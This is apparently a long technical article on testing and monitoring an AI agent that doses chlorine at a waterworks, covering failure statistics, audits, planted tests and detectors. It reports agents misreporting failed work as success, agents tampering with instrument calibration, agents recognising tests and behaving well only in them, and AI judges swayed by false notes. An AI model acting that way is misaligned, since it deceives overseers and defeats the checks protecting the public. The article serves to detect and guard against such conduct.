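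The number of trials is therefore no longer the main obstacle. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then about whether the simulator and the method for judging outcomes are correct. They also rejected a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, which other writers had attributed to them, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

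### Getting more from fewer trials

Engineers can shorten a test by counting what they already know as evidence. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a prior, a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing, but hardly anyone can justify a full distribution. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial description of the prior and then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits it.

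Suppose the utility's engineers can defend 90% confidence that the dangerous rate is no higher than one in a million. The worst prior consistent with this puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in a million and the other 10% just above the limit of 1 in 100,000. After n clean changes, the confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least

0.9 × (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ]

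which reaches 95% at about 83,000 changes. If the engineers can defend only 50% confidence, they need about 327,000, more than under the rule of three. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, likewise expect a substantial benefit only where the design itself gives strong grounds for expecting safety.

An interlock can provide such grounds, but the agent's good record in an earlier version is weaker support. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that carry evidence across a software change, some of which assume that the change was an improvement. That assumption is uncertain for a new AI model, which may be better on average but worse at dosing chlorine.

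Deliberately difficult tests can reduce the number of trials needed far more. Manufacturers run components hot so that they fail sooner, and Pan and colleagues adapt this accelerated testing to AI by using hostile inputs, injected errors and altered environments instead of heat. Suppose dangerous violations at the waterworks happen only when two instruments disagree, which the plant's records show happens in 1 of every 500 changes. An overall rate of 1 violation in 100,000 changes then corresponds to 1 in 200 among those where the instruments disagree, and 600 trials with disagreeing instruments and no violations would support that rate. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that violations don't happen under other conditions. If the agent also misbehaves after heavy rain, the 600 trials won't show it. Kalra and Paddock suggested accelerated and scenario tests as a supplement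 to road mileage, according to GlobalSpec, and such tests should be a supplement here too.

The utility can also test the safeguards instead of the agent. By the rule of three, 300 refusals in a row support a failure probability below 1 in 100 for the pump controller, and 30 successes in a row support one below 1 in 10 for each of the analyser and the hand test. At those limits, the three safeguards together would let through 1 extreme dose in 10,000 if they failed independently, and testing them would take 360 trials in all. The trials have to include different commands, restarts and power cuts, because repeating one command 300 times shows little more than trying it once. Testing each safeguard separately cannot establish that the three fail independently, however many trials the utility runs.

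### When failed attempts leave something behind

Some dangerous acts need several steps, and developers often test each one separately by starting the agent from a prepared position. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, work out what it means if every one of those tests comes back clean. The answer depends on what the agent keeps after a failed attempt. Let the task have k steps, each with a small success probability p, and let the agent make B attempts at single steps. The probability that it completes the task is about

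Bpᵏ if every failure sends it back to the start

(Bp)ᵏ / k! if it keeps every step it has completed

In their example, a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten trials of each step. The developer wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completion stays below 1 in 100. The 40 trials cover at least 169 attempts if failures reset the agent's progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

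To cause a severe overdose at the waterworks, the agent would have to take roughly these steps: find the maintenance password, log in, raise the controller's limit, and raise the analyser's alarm setting. Once it has written the password to a file, it does not have to find it again. If staff change the password and restore the settings after every suspicious event, they undo this progress and move the plant towards the safer formula.

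### Running the same task again

A test can also repeat a task to see whether the result changes. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that an inexpensive model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts at airline customer-service tasks, but succeeded in all five of five attempts on only 8.0% of the tasks. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 0.2%, so the model was evidently dependable on a few tasks and erratic on many others. Nothing in the record of a run that broke the airline's policy distinguished it from other runs.

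Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency with a score that averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on a task. A task that the agent passes 90% of the time scores 0.8², or 0.64. A score this low is reasonable for the waterworks agent, which makes eight changes in about an hour. At a 90% success rate, the chance of eight passes in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

The researchers ran each task five times, so a single task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04. A task with a true success rate of 90% gets a perfect score in 59% of such tests, and a task that succeeds half the time at random scores 0.2 on average instead of 0. The scores become informative when averaged over many tasks, but a utility concerned with one task should repeat it far more than five times.

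Consistency is one of four properties that Rabanser and colleagues measure.

| Property | What the test does | Main calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeats the same task | Variation in outcomes, in the actions taken and in cost |
| Robustness | Rewords the request, makes tools fail, changes data formats | Accuracy under the change divided by ordinary accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Asks the agent afterwards how confident it is | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
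| Safety | Has an AI judge look for broken rules | Frequency and severity of violations |

Safety has two components. Compliance is the share of runs with no violation:

S(compliance) = runs without a violation / all runs

For harm severity, each run with a violation receives a weight w according to its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is

S(harm) = 1 − average w over the runs with a violation

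so a higher score means milder harm. The combined safety score is 1 − (1 − S(compliance)) × (1 − S(harm)).

Suppose an agent commits violations in 4 runs out of 100, three of low severity and one of high severity. Compliance is 0.96, the average weight is 0.44, and the combined score is about 0.98. A second agent commits one catastrophic violation in 100 runs and scores slightly better, at 0.99, because the weights count one catastrophe as equal to four trivial breaches. A waterworks would need weights from its own hazard analysis, in which poisoning a town counts many thousands of times more than wasting a drum of chlorine.

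### What the evaluation of 15 models found

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, with a database of bookings and rules on refunds. GAIA consists of 165 research questions that require browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. Where they could, they turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output, so the remaining variation came from other sources such as rounding in parallel computation. They also tested five rewordings of each task and introduced faults into 20% of tool calls.

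Newer models broke the rules much less often in the airline tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation throughout, and severe violations were rare. This is progress, but the test was small. Five runs of 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even a model with no violations would only have been shown to have a violation rate below about 2.3%. If repeats of the same task tend to end the same way, the runs are closer to 26 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 11%.

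Consistency of outcome stayed low, which held down the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The order could matter at the waterworks, where an agent might raise the dose before checking the analyser instead of after.

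Most models recovered well from failed tools. Rewording a request caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may run a different search. The utility should therefore collect the phrases its own shift staff use and test with those.

Newer models were also better at estimating how often they succeed, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, and some recent ones were worse. If an agent is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence in every dosing change, its confidence scores don't help an approver choose which changes to check.

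### Why safety stays out of the average

Including safety in an average could hide a rare catastrophe and even raise the agent's overall score. If an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three properties and does catastrophic harm in 1 run in 100, its safety score of 0.99 would raise the average to 0.85, even though its safety record ought to disqualify it. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint that an agent must meet separately. Similarly, within the safety score, they weight each run by its worst violation, so that many trivial breaches can't dilute a serious one.

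Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful while models still make mistakes, because models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail, and high accuracy on a benchmark can collapse when somebody rewords the request. A broader objection is that capable enough models will be reliable anyway, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at 100% accuracy, but reply that models are far from it on realistic tasks and that new benchmarks keep getting harder.

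The reply is sound for the tasks they tested, but it relies on agents being far from perfect, and the pace of progress weakens that argument. For safety-critical work, a better answer is that the consistency score may well lose its usefulness as models improve, but reliability will still need to be measured. An agent that fails 1 time in 1,000 has a consistency score of 0.996, and one that fails 1 time in 100,000 scores 0.99996. These scores are practically the same, yet over a year's dosing the first agent fails 73 times and the second probably once or not at all. When the score can no longer separate such agents, an operator has to go back to counting failures over very many trials.

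Some users don't want all of these properties, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out any that conflict with the system's task. For example, a brainstorming tool should give different answers each time, but varied answers have little benefit in a dosing agent.

### What can invalidate a clean result

The rule of three assumes independent trials. Suppose the utility's 3,000 trials are 100 situations run 30 times each. If the situation alone decides whether the agent oversteps, the utility has only 100 independent trials, and a clean record supports a rate below 3 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. Real agents fall between these two cases, and in AuthorizationBench violations tended to recur in the same combinations of task and configuration. Salako and Zhao (2022) account for this correlation in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* by adding a second unknown,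 the probability that a run fails given that the one before it failed.

Dependence between steps also distorts multi-step estimates. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a hidden condition that makes every step succeed whenever it holds. If it holds 1 time in 100, two steps tested separately would each succeed 1 time in 100. Multiplying those rates gives 1 in 10,000 for the pair, but the true figure is 1 in 100 because the steps succeed together. One misleading tool description could have this effect at the waterworks.

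Test conditions matter just as much. Littlewood and Strigini say that trials must be a statistically fair sample of real use, and note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The utility could replay last year's river data, but recorded chlorine readings don't respond to the agent's doses, so it needs a simulator in which they do. Test sessions also have to run as long as real shifts, as Summer Yue's case showed. An agent that can tell a simulator from a plant may behave differently in each. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that their guarantees assume test results carry over to deployment, and that the test does not check this assumption.

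Then there is whoever, or whatever, decides that a run was clean. If the judge misses a share m of violations, n apparently clean trials support only

p < 3 / (n × (1 − m))

If the judge misses half of the violations, 3,000 clean trials support a violation rate of at most 1 in 500. If it misses 90%, they support at most 1 in 100. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI model, GPT-4o, as their judge and list this among the study's limitations. How well such judges catch an agent's false claims of success also matters for monitoring in operation. The waterworks can avoid much of the problem by checking the controller's log against the agent's contract.

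Answer keys can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Nearly all the models scored better on safety and predictability on the corrected set. Under the faulty keys, an agent that confidently did the right thing was marked down as overconfident.

A test result applies only to the configuration that was tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software, with some new road testing for each version of a self-driving car. Changing an AI agent's prompt or tools also calls for new testing, though Pan and colleagues call for retesting only the parts that the change affects. Even a fix can make a system worse. Littlewood and Strigini put no upper limit on the harm a bad fix can do, and they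 see a long period of failure-free operation afterwards as the only way to regain confidence.

The system can also change without any action by the utility, as when a supplier updates a data feed. Princeton's summary of the project therefore recommends repeating tests at regular intervals. If the model's supplier releases a new version every three months and the full test takes 35 days on one simulator, testing will take up more than a third of the time between releases. With ten simulators, the test would take only a few days. The contract with the supplier should forbid unannounced changes to the model and require the old version to remain available until the new one has passed the test.

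## Detecting silent violations in operation

A test result covers only the test's conditions, so the waterworks has to keep looking for violations once the agent controls the real pump. The figures managers usually watch may not reveal them. Suppose the agent breaks its contract by changing the calibration of the outlet analyser so that it reads 0.2 milligrams per litre too low. The agent then raises the dose until the reading returns to 0.5, which puts the true level at 0.7, a harmless level but above the permitted range.

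The pump never stops, so uptime is 100%. The analyser's record shows chlorine in range all night, so the agent has apparently completed its task. Customers notice nothing, so they don't complain. The approver accepts every dosing change because each one is small and makes sense given the reading. All four measures look normal, but staff can no longer trust the instrument they use to judge the dose.

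Something similar happens when agents write software. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, examined 1,030 runs in which agents had to write or repair security-sensitive code. In 170 of them, the code passed the available functional tests but still contained a security flaw, and AI models assigned to review the code did not stop it. All the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so a current one would probably leave fewer flaws, but functional tests would still not check for them.

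A reported success can also hide a breach of procedure, such as a skipped policy check. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites a study that found such breaches in 27–78% of reported successes on a customer-service benchmark.

### Detected and undetected failures

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a safety device's dangerous failures that its automatic diagnostics detect:

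DC = λ(DD) / λ(D)

Here λ(D) is the rate of all dangerous failures and λ(DD) is the rate of those that the diagnostics detect. The undetected rate is λ(D) × (1 − DC), as Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* glossary entry explains. An operator can apply the same formula to an agent's violations. If automatic checks report 60% of the waterworks' 73 violations a year, about 29 go unreported.

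Periodic manual tests find some of what the diagnostics miss. The safety consultancy exida compares two products in *How to calculate proof test coverage*. With the first, 18 of every 100 dangerous failures escape both the diagnostics and the manual test. The second has better diagnostics, which detect 90 of the 100. Although the same manual test finds only 2 of the remaining 10, just 8 failures escape both checks. An operator should therefore judge a set of checks by how many failures escape all of them.

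The time to detection matters as well, because some violations have lasting effects. The average number in force at any moment is

undetected violations a year × average years until somebody finds them

If all 29 silent violations were lasting changes, like the altered calibration, and staff took six months to find each one, about 15 would be in force at any time. If staff took a day, the average would be 0.08. An operator who uses known cases to calculate the average time taken to find a violation will underestimate it, because those cases exclude violations that nobody has found yet.

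Manufacturers can estimate λ(D) by analysing how each component fails. Nobody can do that for an AI agent, so the waterworks doesn't know the total number of violations and can't work out the coverage from its alerts alone. Two alerts in a month could mean two violations with full coverage or 20 with coverage of 10%.

### What agents report about their own work

The cheapest detector is the agent's own report. Advani studied how often that report is wrong when a task fails, using 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with models from eight families. In a typical case, an agent told the customer that it had updated a reservation and paid a refund, but the airline's database contained no record of either. The measure is the share of failed tasks in which the agent claimed success:

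false-success share = Pr[claimed | failed]

The share was 45% for airline tasks and 48% for retail tasks, but only 3% for telecom support. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, which may have discouraged or exposed false claims. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on one such domain and 15 cases. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

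Newer models still make false claims. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents controlled robots and had to state whether they had succeeded. OpenAI's Astra falsely claimed success in 15% of its failed attempts, and two systems running Anthropic's Opus models did so in 34% and 27% of theirs. The other failures were not all reported honestly, because some attempts ended before the agent made any claim.

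Similar errors occur in real work. For *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 randomly sampled reports from developers' sessions against records of what the agent had done, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had admitted were wrong, 69% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had examined the old version, which was still running. This error would be easy to miss because the agent had run a real check and got a real result.

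These studies concern failed or misdescribed work. An agent that commits a violation while completing its task has no failure to misreport, so the studies are weak evidence of how often agents conceal violations. They are still good evidence that a report of success can't rule out a violation. In the 290 reports of file misuse, most agents carried on after the harm.

### Making the agent measure before it claims

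Mechanical parts are easier to check than conversations, because software can measure them exactly. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, asked four models to write code that builds parts such as flanges and brackets. They counted a failure as silent if the code produced a valid solid, the agent claimed to be done, and the part failed at least one check:

silent-failure rate = Pr[valid ∧ claimed ∧ not pass]

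When agents submitted a design without seeing any measurements, 22 of 156 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. In another condition, agents received measurements of each design and had to see those of the final version before the software accepted their claim. Silent failures then fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%). Claim precision, the share of claims that were true, rose from 64% to 96%:

claim precision = Pr[pass | claimed]

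In another condition, agents had the same measurements but didn't have to see those of the final version before making a claim. They had 14 silent failures, compared with 5 when they had to look, and claim precision was only 68%. The difference in failures could just about be due to chance (p = 0.056), but the difference in precision is far too large for that. Access to measurements seems to help much less when agents can make claims without looking at them.

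Advani's measure isn't directly comparable with that of Rodrigues and colleagues, because Advani divides by failures and they divide by all attempts. Advani's 616 false successes are about 6% of all the conversations.

Any count of silent failures depends on how thorough the checks are, and the original checks were too lenient. One accepted holes that stopped partway through a plate. When the researchers tightened the checks and regraded 519 attempts, 18 passes became failures, which exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set. An expert's blind review also found cases where the checks were too strict.

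The waterworks could apply the same rule by rejecting a report of "dose adjusted" until the agent has read the analyser after the change. That would catch honest mistakes, but not the altered calibration, because the reading would be wrong.

### AI judges and simpler detectors

Operators often ask a second model to read the record and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani scored such judges by a measure called AUROC, the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success:

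AUROC = Pr[score(false success) > score(real success)]

with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.5. None of the five judge models exceeded 0.65 under any of the prompts, even with the full specification of the task. They tended to accept confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

A simple text classifier, trained on labelled examples to recognise words and word pairs that tend to accompany false success, scored 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. When each detector flagged the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms. The classifier also relied on the vocabulary of its domain. Its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, so a waterworks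 would need its own labelled examples.

Those judges are now old models, and a better procedure can improve detection substantially. Yang, He and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra that splits a report into separate claims and compares each with the agent's records. It found 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Both versions could search the records, so the gain came from guidance on what to look for. Advani's results therefore don't rule out using AI judges for this job.

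A judge that can inspect the real system can still be swayed by suggestion. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave judges tools to run code, query databases and open files. They then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The note reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. One judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved, but still failed the run. In at least two thirds of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge similarly found the right answer and then deferred to the note. A utility should therefore not show its judge the agent's summary or another reviewer's opinion before the judge has decided.

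Judges can also err by flagging too much. In *PROBE* (2026), an AI judge caught 38 of the 42 policy violations that human annotators had identified, a recall of 90%. (Recall is the share of violations caught, or 1 minus the miss rate.) But the judge also flagged 121 of the 165 cases that the humans had cleared (73%), which makes its high recall less impressive.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, proposes a correction for tests that insert faults into clean runs. Paired discrimination is the judge's flag rate on the altered runs minus its flag rate on the same runs before alteration:

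paired discrimination = Pr[flag | fault inserted] − Pr[flag | same run, no fault]

One judge was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. It appeared to catch between 34% and 76% of four kinds of fault. But none of these faults changed the reply, so the judge's input was the same with or without them. Its paired discrimination was therefore zero, meaning it had not detected any of the faults.

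### False alarms when violations are rare

A detector that works well on a balanced test can be almost useless when violations are rare. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on the share of actions that are violations (r), the detector's recall (T) and its false-alarm rate (F):

precision = rT / (rT + (1 − r)F)

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a detector that measures how far a model's internal activity differs from its activity in successful runs. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision was 0.25 when 5% of runs failed and 0.06 when 1% did. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of failed runs.

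At the waterworks, where one change in 1,000 is a violation, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would catch 46 of the 73 violations a year. It would also raise about 7,300 false alarms a year, or 20 a day, so only one alert in 160 would be correct. Staff would soon learn to dismiss the alerts. The researchers recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review, which makes better use of limited review time.

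A fixed rule can do far better because it can have a much lower false-alarm rate. Suppose a rule that compares the controller's log with the agent's contract also catches 63% of violations, but wrongly flags only one permitted change in 10,000. It would raise about seven false alarms a year, and 86% of its alerts would be correct. The waterworks should use rules wherever the contract allows, and use AI judges only for violations that rules can't express.

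### Comparing the agent's account with the plant

The most direct method is to ignore the agent's account at first and inspect the system. *StateAct* (2026) describes such a check for agents that operate computers. When the agent says it has finished, a separate checker receives only the original task and read-only access to the machine, and never sees the agent's messages or plan. It must find the file or database that the task named, and it doesn't accept evidence from other files that the agent created.

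At the waterworks, software could compare every setting in the control system with the last approved copy each night. This would reveal the altered calibration after 12 hours on average, if such changes are equally likely at any time of day. If each check caught only half of the altered settings, detection would take a day longer on average, because later checks would have to catch the rest.

The comparison should include physical quantities, since logs can be wrong too. If the controller's log shows an average dose of 1.6 litres an hour, the pump should have used about 38 litres in a day. If the gauge on the chemical tank shows a drop of 46 litres, the log doesn't account for about 8 of them. The cause may be a leak, a faulty gauge or an unrecorded command, and the comparison doesn't show which.

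Consistency checks of this kind are useful because software can return a wrong answer and still report success. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that 11 of the 15 public research databases tested did this in response to at least one plausible mistake. Some ignored a misspelled filter and returned the count for all records, which in one case was 691 times too large. The researchers caught such errors by running two further queries to check that the number of records that meet a condition, plus the number that don't, equals the total.

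The response to a detected fault matters as much as the detection. In their tests on seven models, agents gave a wrong answer 74.0% of the time when the database had a hidden fault. A warning reduced this only to 70.1%, because the agents usually reported the suspect number anyway. When the program around the model withheld the number, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, mostly because the agent then said it couldn't determine the answer. Likewise, if the waterworks' meters disagree, the control system should withhold the suspect reading from the agent, because a warning in the prompt may change very little.

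This method misses any change the agent reverses before the comparison. If an agent alters the calibration at midnight and restores it at five, a check at six will find no difference. A log of every change would show both steps, provided the agent can't edit the log.

### Auditing a random sample

A person can check a random sample of the agent's actions against its contract, using the plant's own records. By the rule of three, if one action in 1,000 is a violation, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The waterworks could spread this over a year by auditing about 58 of its 1,400 dosing changes each week. At five minutes per action, the whole sample would take 250 hours.

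The sample can also be used to estimate the year's total. If the auditor finds three violations among 3,000 changes, the best estimate for the year's 73,000 changes is 73 violations, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15 to 213. An audit of this size can show that the violation rate is not ten times higher than assumed, but it can't detect a 50% increase. It is also nearly useless for finding dangerous violations directly, because if they occur once in 100,000 changes, the sample has only a 3% chance of containing one.

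Auditors miss violations too. If they miss half of the violations in the changes they review, the chance of finding at least one in 3,000 changes falls from 95% to 78%. Incomplete records also reduce the chance of finding a violation. When Yang, He and colleagues audited coding agents' reports, they had to leave some claims unresolved because the evidence no longer existed or was inconclusive. Before the agent starts work, the waterworks should decide which records to keep.

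The audit sample has to come from everything that happened in the control system, including actions under other people's accounts. An audit of dosing changes alone would miss the altered calibration. The sample must also be random. If staff audit only the actions that a detector ranks as most suspicious, they will find more violations for the same effort, but they can't use the result to estimate the total. A utility can run both kinds of audit if it keeps their results separate.

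### Planting tests

Airports face the same problem with bombs in luggage, which are so rare that they can't measure a security officer's miss rate by waiting for real ones. They use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored picture of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. If the officer presses the button for a suspected threat, a message appears saying that it was a test. The system records every hit and miss.

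In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The machines added a threat to 2.9% of bags. The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. With hard enough images, about 100 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7. Officers' scores also predicted how well they did when people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, which is good evidence that planted tests measure something useful.

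Decisions about individuals need more data. By the researchers' formula, raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 would take nearly four times as many tests, or about 390 per person. This is a problem for the waterworks if it follows the earlier advice to cut approval prompts from 200 a day to five. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, an approver who sees 200 prompts a day would receive 100 tests in about 17 days. An approver who sees five a day would need nearly two years to receive that many. The waterworks could plant one test a day instead, but then a sixth of the prompts would be tests.

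Wolfe's experiments suggest that more frequent tests would also raise the catch rate, because they make targets less rare. But the measured miss rate applies to an approver who regularly receives tests, and it may rise if the tests stop.

Tests for an automatic monitor are simpler. Software can copy the record of a real shift, insert one violation, such as a login from a maintenance account, and send the copy to the monitor. The altered record never reaches the pump, so the test can't affect the water. If the monitor misses the violation in 20 of 100 altered copies, its miss rate is about 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 29%. Staff should also send unaltered copies, as Mohammadi's correction requires. A monitor that flags 80 of 100 altered copies and 5 of 100 unaltered ones has a paired discrimination of 0.75.

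The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real violations occurred. If a monitor catches 80% of planted violations and has found 40 real ones this year, there were probably about 50. This assumes that real violations are as easy to catch as planted ones. They may well be harder, because staff can only plant violations they have thought of.

### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for violations. Suppose a rule-based monitor finds 40 in a year and a separate human review finds 30, of which 12 are the same. The review found 12 of the monitor's 40, so it seems to catch 30% of violations. Its own 30 finds would then be 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

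N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of violations each detector found, and m is the number both found. Together the detectors found 58 different violations, so they missed about 42. At 73,000 changes a year, 100 violations is a rate of 1 in 730, and about one a year would be dangerous. The estimate is rough because m is so small. A standard approximation gives a range from about 65 to 130, so the assumed 73 is still possible.

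The formula works only if the detectors are independent, meaning that a violation caught by one is no more likely to be caught by the other. Usually some violations are more obvious than others, and both detectors tend to catch those. If obvious cases raised the number in common to 20, the estimate would fall to 60 violations, of which both detectors missed only 10, even though the true number had not changed. The method therefore tends to underestimate how many violations were missed. Scores from Advani's text classifier and best judge, for example, had a correlation of 0.41, although the two worked in quite different ways.

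Sharing information makes this worse. If the human reviewers see the monitor's alerts first, they will confirm many of them, and the overlap will be weak evidence of what they could have found alone. The false notes in the experiment by Brown and colleagues influenced AI judges in a similar way. Each detector should finish before anyone compares the results, and ideally the two should use different evidence, such as login records for one and chemical measurements for the other.

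False alarms cause the opposite error. If 10 of the monitor's 40 finds were not violations, and none of those 10 were among the 12 that both detectors found, the correct estimate would be 75. Somebody must therefore confirm each find before it enters the calculation. No version of this method can count a violation that leaves no trace in either detector's evidence.

A second detector also adds cost, and Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent. To limit this cost, the waterworks could run the second detector for one month in each quarter and apply the formula only to those months.

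### Testing the monitor

A monitor can stop working without anyone noticing, because it then raises no alerts, just like a working monitor with nothing to report. This may happen when its data feed breaks, a supplier updates the model behind it, or somebody changes a rule.

The formula for testing a stop circuit, λT/2, also applies to a monitor that can fail silently. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024) derives it by averaging the probability that the device has failed, which rises from zero after each test to about λT just before the next. If a monitor fails silently once every five years on average, λ is 0.2 a year, and the monitor is down about 10% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.8% with monthly tests.

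The test has to find every kind of failure for this to hold. HSE notes that real tests often don't, because some failures can't be tested directly and others can't be tested while the plant is running. The 61508 Association calls dangerous failures residual if neither diagnostics nor periodic tests reveal them. If a test finds a share C of failures, and the rest persist until somebody replaces the monitor after M years, the average is about

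C × λT/2 + (1 − C) × λM/2

Suppose the monthly test finds 70% of failures and the utility replaces the monitor every five years. The monitor is then down about 15% of the time, more than it would be with a perfect yearly test. Testing more often would hardly help, because nearly all of that downtime comes from failures the test can't find. A typical weak test is a signal that the monitor's program is running, since the program may be running on an empty data feed.

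Planted violations test the whole path from the data feed to the person who receives the alert. One planted violation a day would cut the share of time lost to failures it can reveal to about 0.03%. Tests should vary, since a monitor that detects a fake login may still miss a changed calibration.

Utilities may overlook this work because of how IEC 61508 defines a dangerous failure. The chipmaker Analog Devices points out that the standard does not count the failure of a diagnostic as a dangerous failure of the safety function. Losing the diagnostic still makes an accident more likely, because the next fault in the safety function will go undetected.

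### Gaming and recognised tests

Any measure that affects people's pay or reputation gives them a reason to improve the number without improving safety. A manager whose target is fewer violations can meet it by auditing less. The utility should fix the sample size in advance and publish it with the violation count. Naagarajan and Streif warn that an operator could use a detector to find failing runs and quietly discard them, so they want the alerts kept in the audit trail, where any deletion would be visible.

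People also learn what a test looks like. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) report that about one projected image in six looks artificial, for example because a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Officers found these poorly aligned threats easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. The researchers estimate that without them the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. A utility with crude tests could see a much larger gap.

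Training can teach an agent to defeat a measure without anyone intending it. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes an agent that tried to deliver some audio clips and failed. In one run it admitted this, and in another it claimed to have delivered them. Both runs earned the full reward because the automatic grader checked only the final state. Such training gives an agent no incentive to report failure truthfully. If the grader were an AI judge that tends to accept confident claims, training might favour the false report. When Advani rewrote honest admissions of failure in a confident style, 20–25% of the verdicts changed, for the text classifiers as well as the judges. A developer who trains an agent against the utility's monitor may get an agent that avoids alerts and still commits violations. The utility should therefore keep its monitoring rules and test cases out of the supplier's training data.

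Tests of the agent itself are the most vulnerable to recognition. Suppose staff leave a fake maintenance password in a file to see whether the agent uses it. If the agent would use a real password with probability p, but recognises a share g of the tests and behaves well in those, the measured rate is

p × (1 − g)

An agent that would misuse 10% of real passwords, but recognises half of the fake ones and leaves those alone, appears to misuse only 5%. The operator can't correct for this without knowing what share of the fakes the agent recognises, so the measured rate is only a lower limit on the true rate. Tests based on events from the plant's own history should be harder to recognise than invented ones. If the aim is to test the monitor, altered copies of old records avoid the problem because the agent isn't involved.

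A monitor built on an AI model might recognise tests too. The best check is to compare how it does on planted violations and on real ones, as the airport researchers did. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of planted violations, but over three years it caught only 4 of the 10 real ones that random audits turned up. If its true recall were 80%, the chance of a result that poor would be less than 1%. The planted tests are then too easy, and the utility should use the audits' figure of 40% until it has better tests.

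### Measures for the waterworks agent

The utility can combine these methods in a short plan. The levels are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical tank level against the pump log, daily | Doses missing from the log | Violations that use no chemical | A gap of more than 2 litres |
| All settings against the approved copy, nightly | Altered calibrations, limits and alarms | Changes reversed before the check | Any difference |
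| Random audit of 750 logged actions a quarter | Any violation that the records show | Most rare, dangerous violations | 3 violations in a quarter |
| 25 planted violations a quarter | A monitor that misses too much | Kinds of violation nobody thought of | 9 misses in a quarter |
| Estimate from two detectors, yearly | A large number of unseen violations | Violations that leave no trace | An estimate above 100 |
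| Full test of the monitor, monthly | A monitor that has stopped working | Faults that the test doesn't exercise | Any failure |

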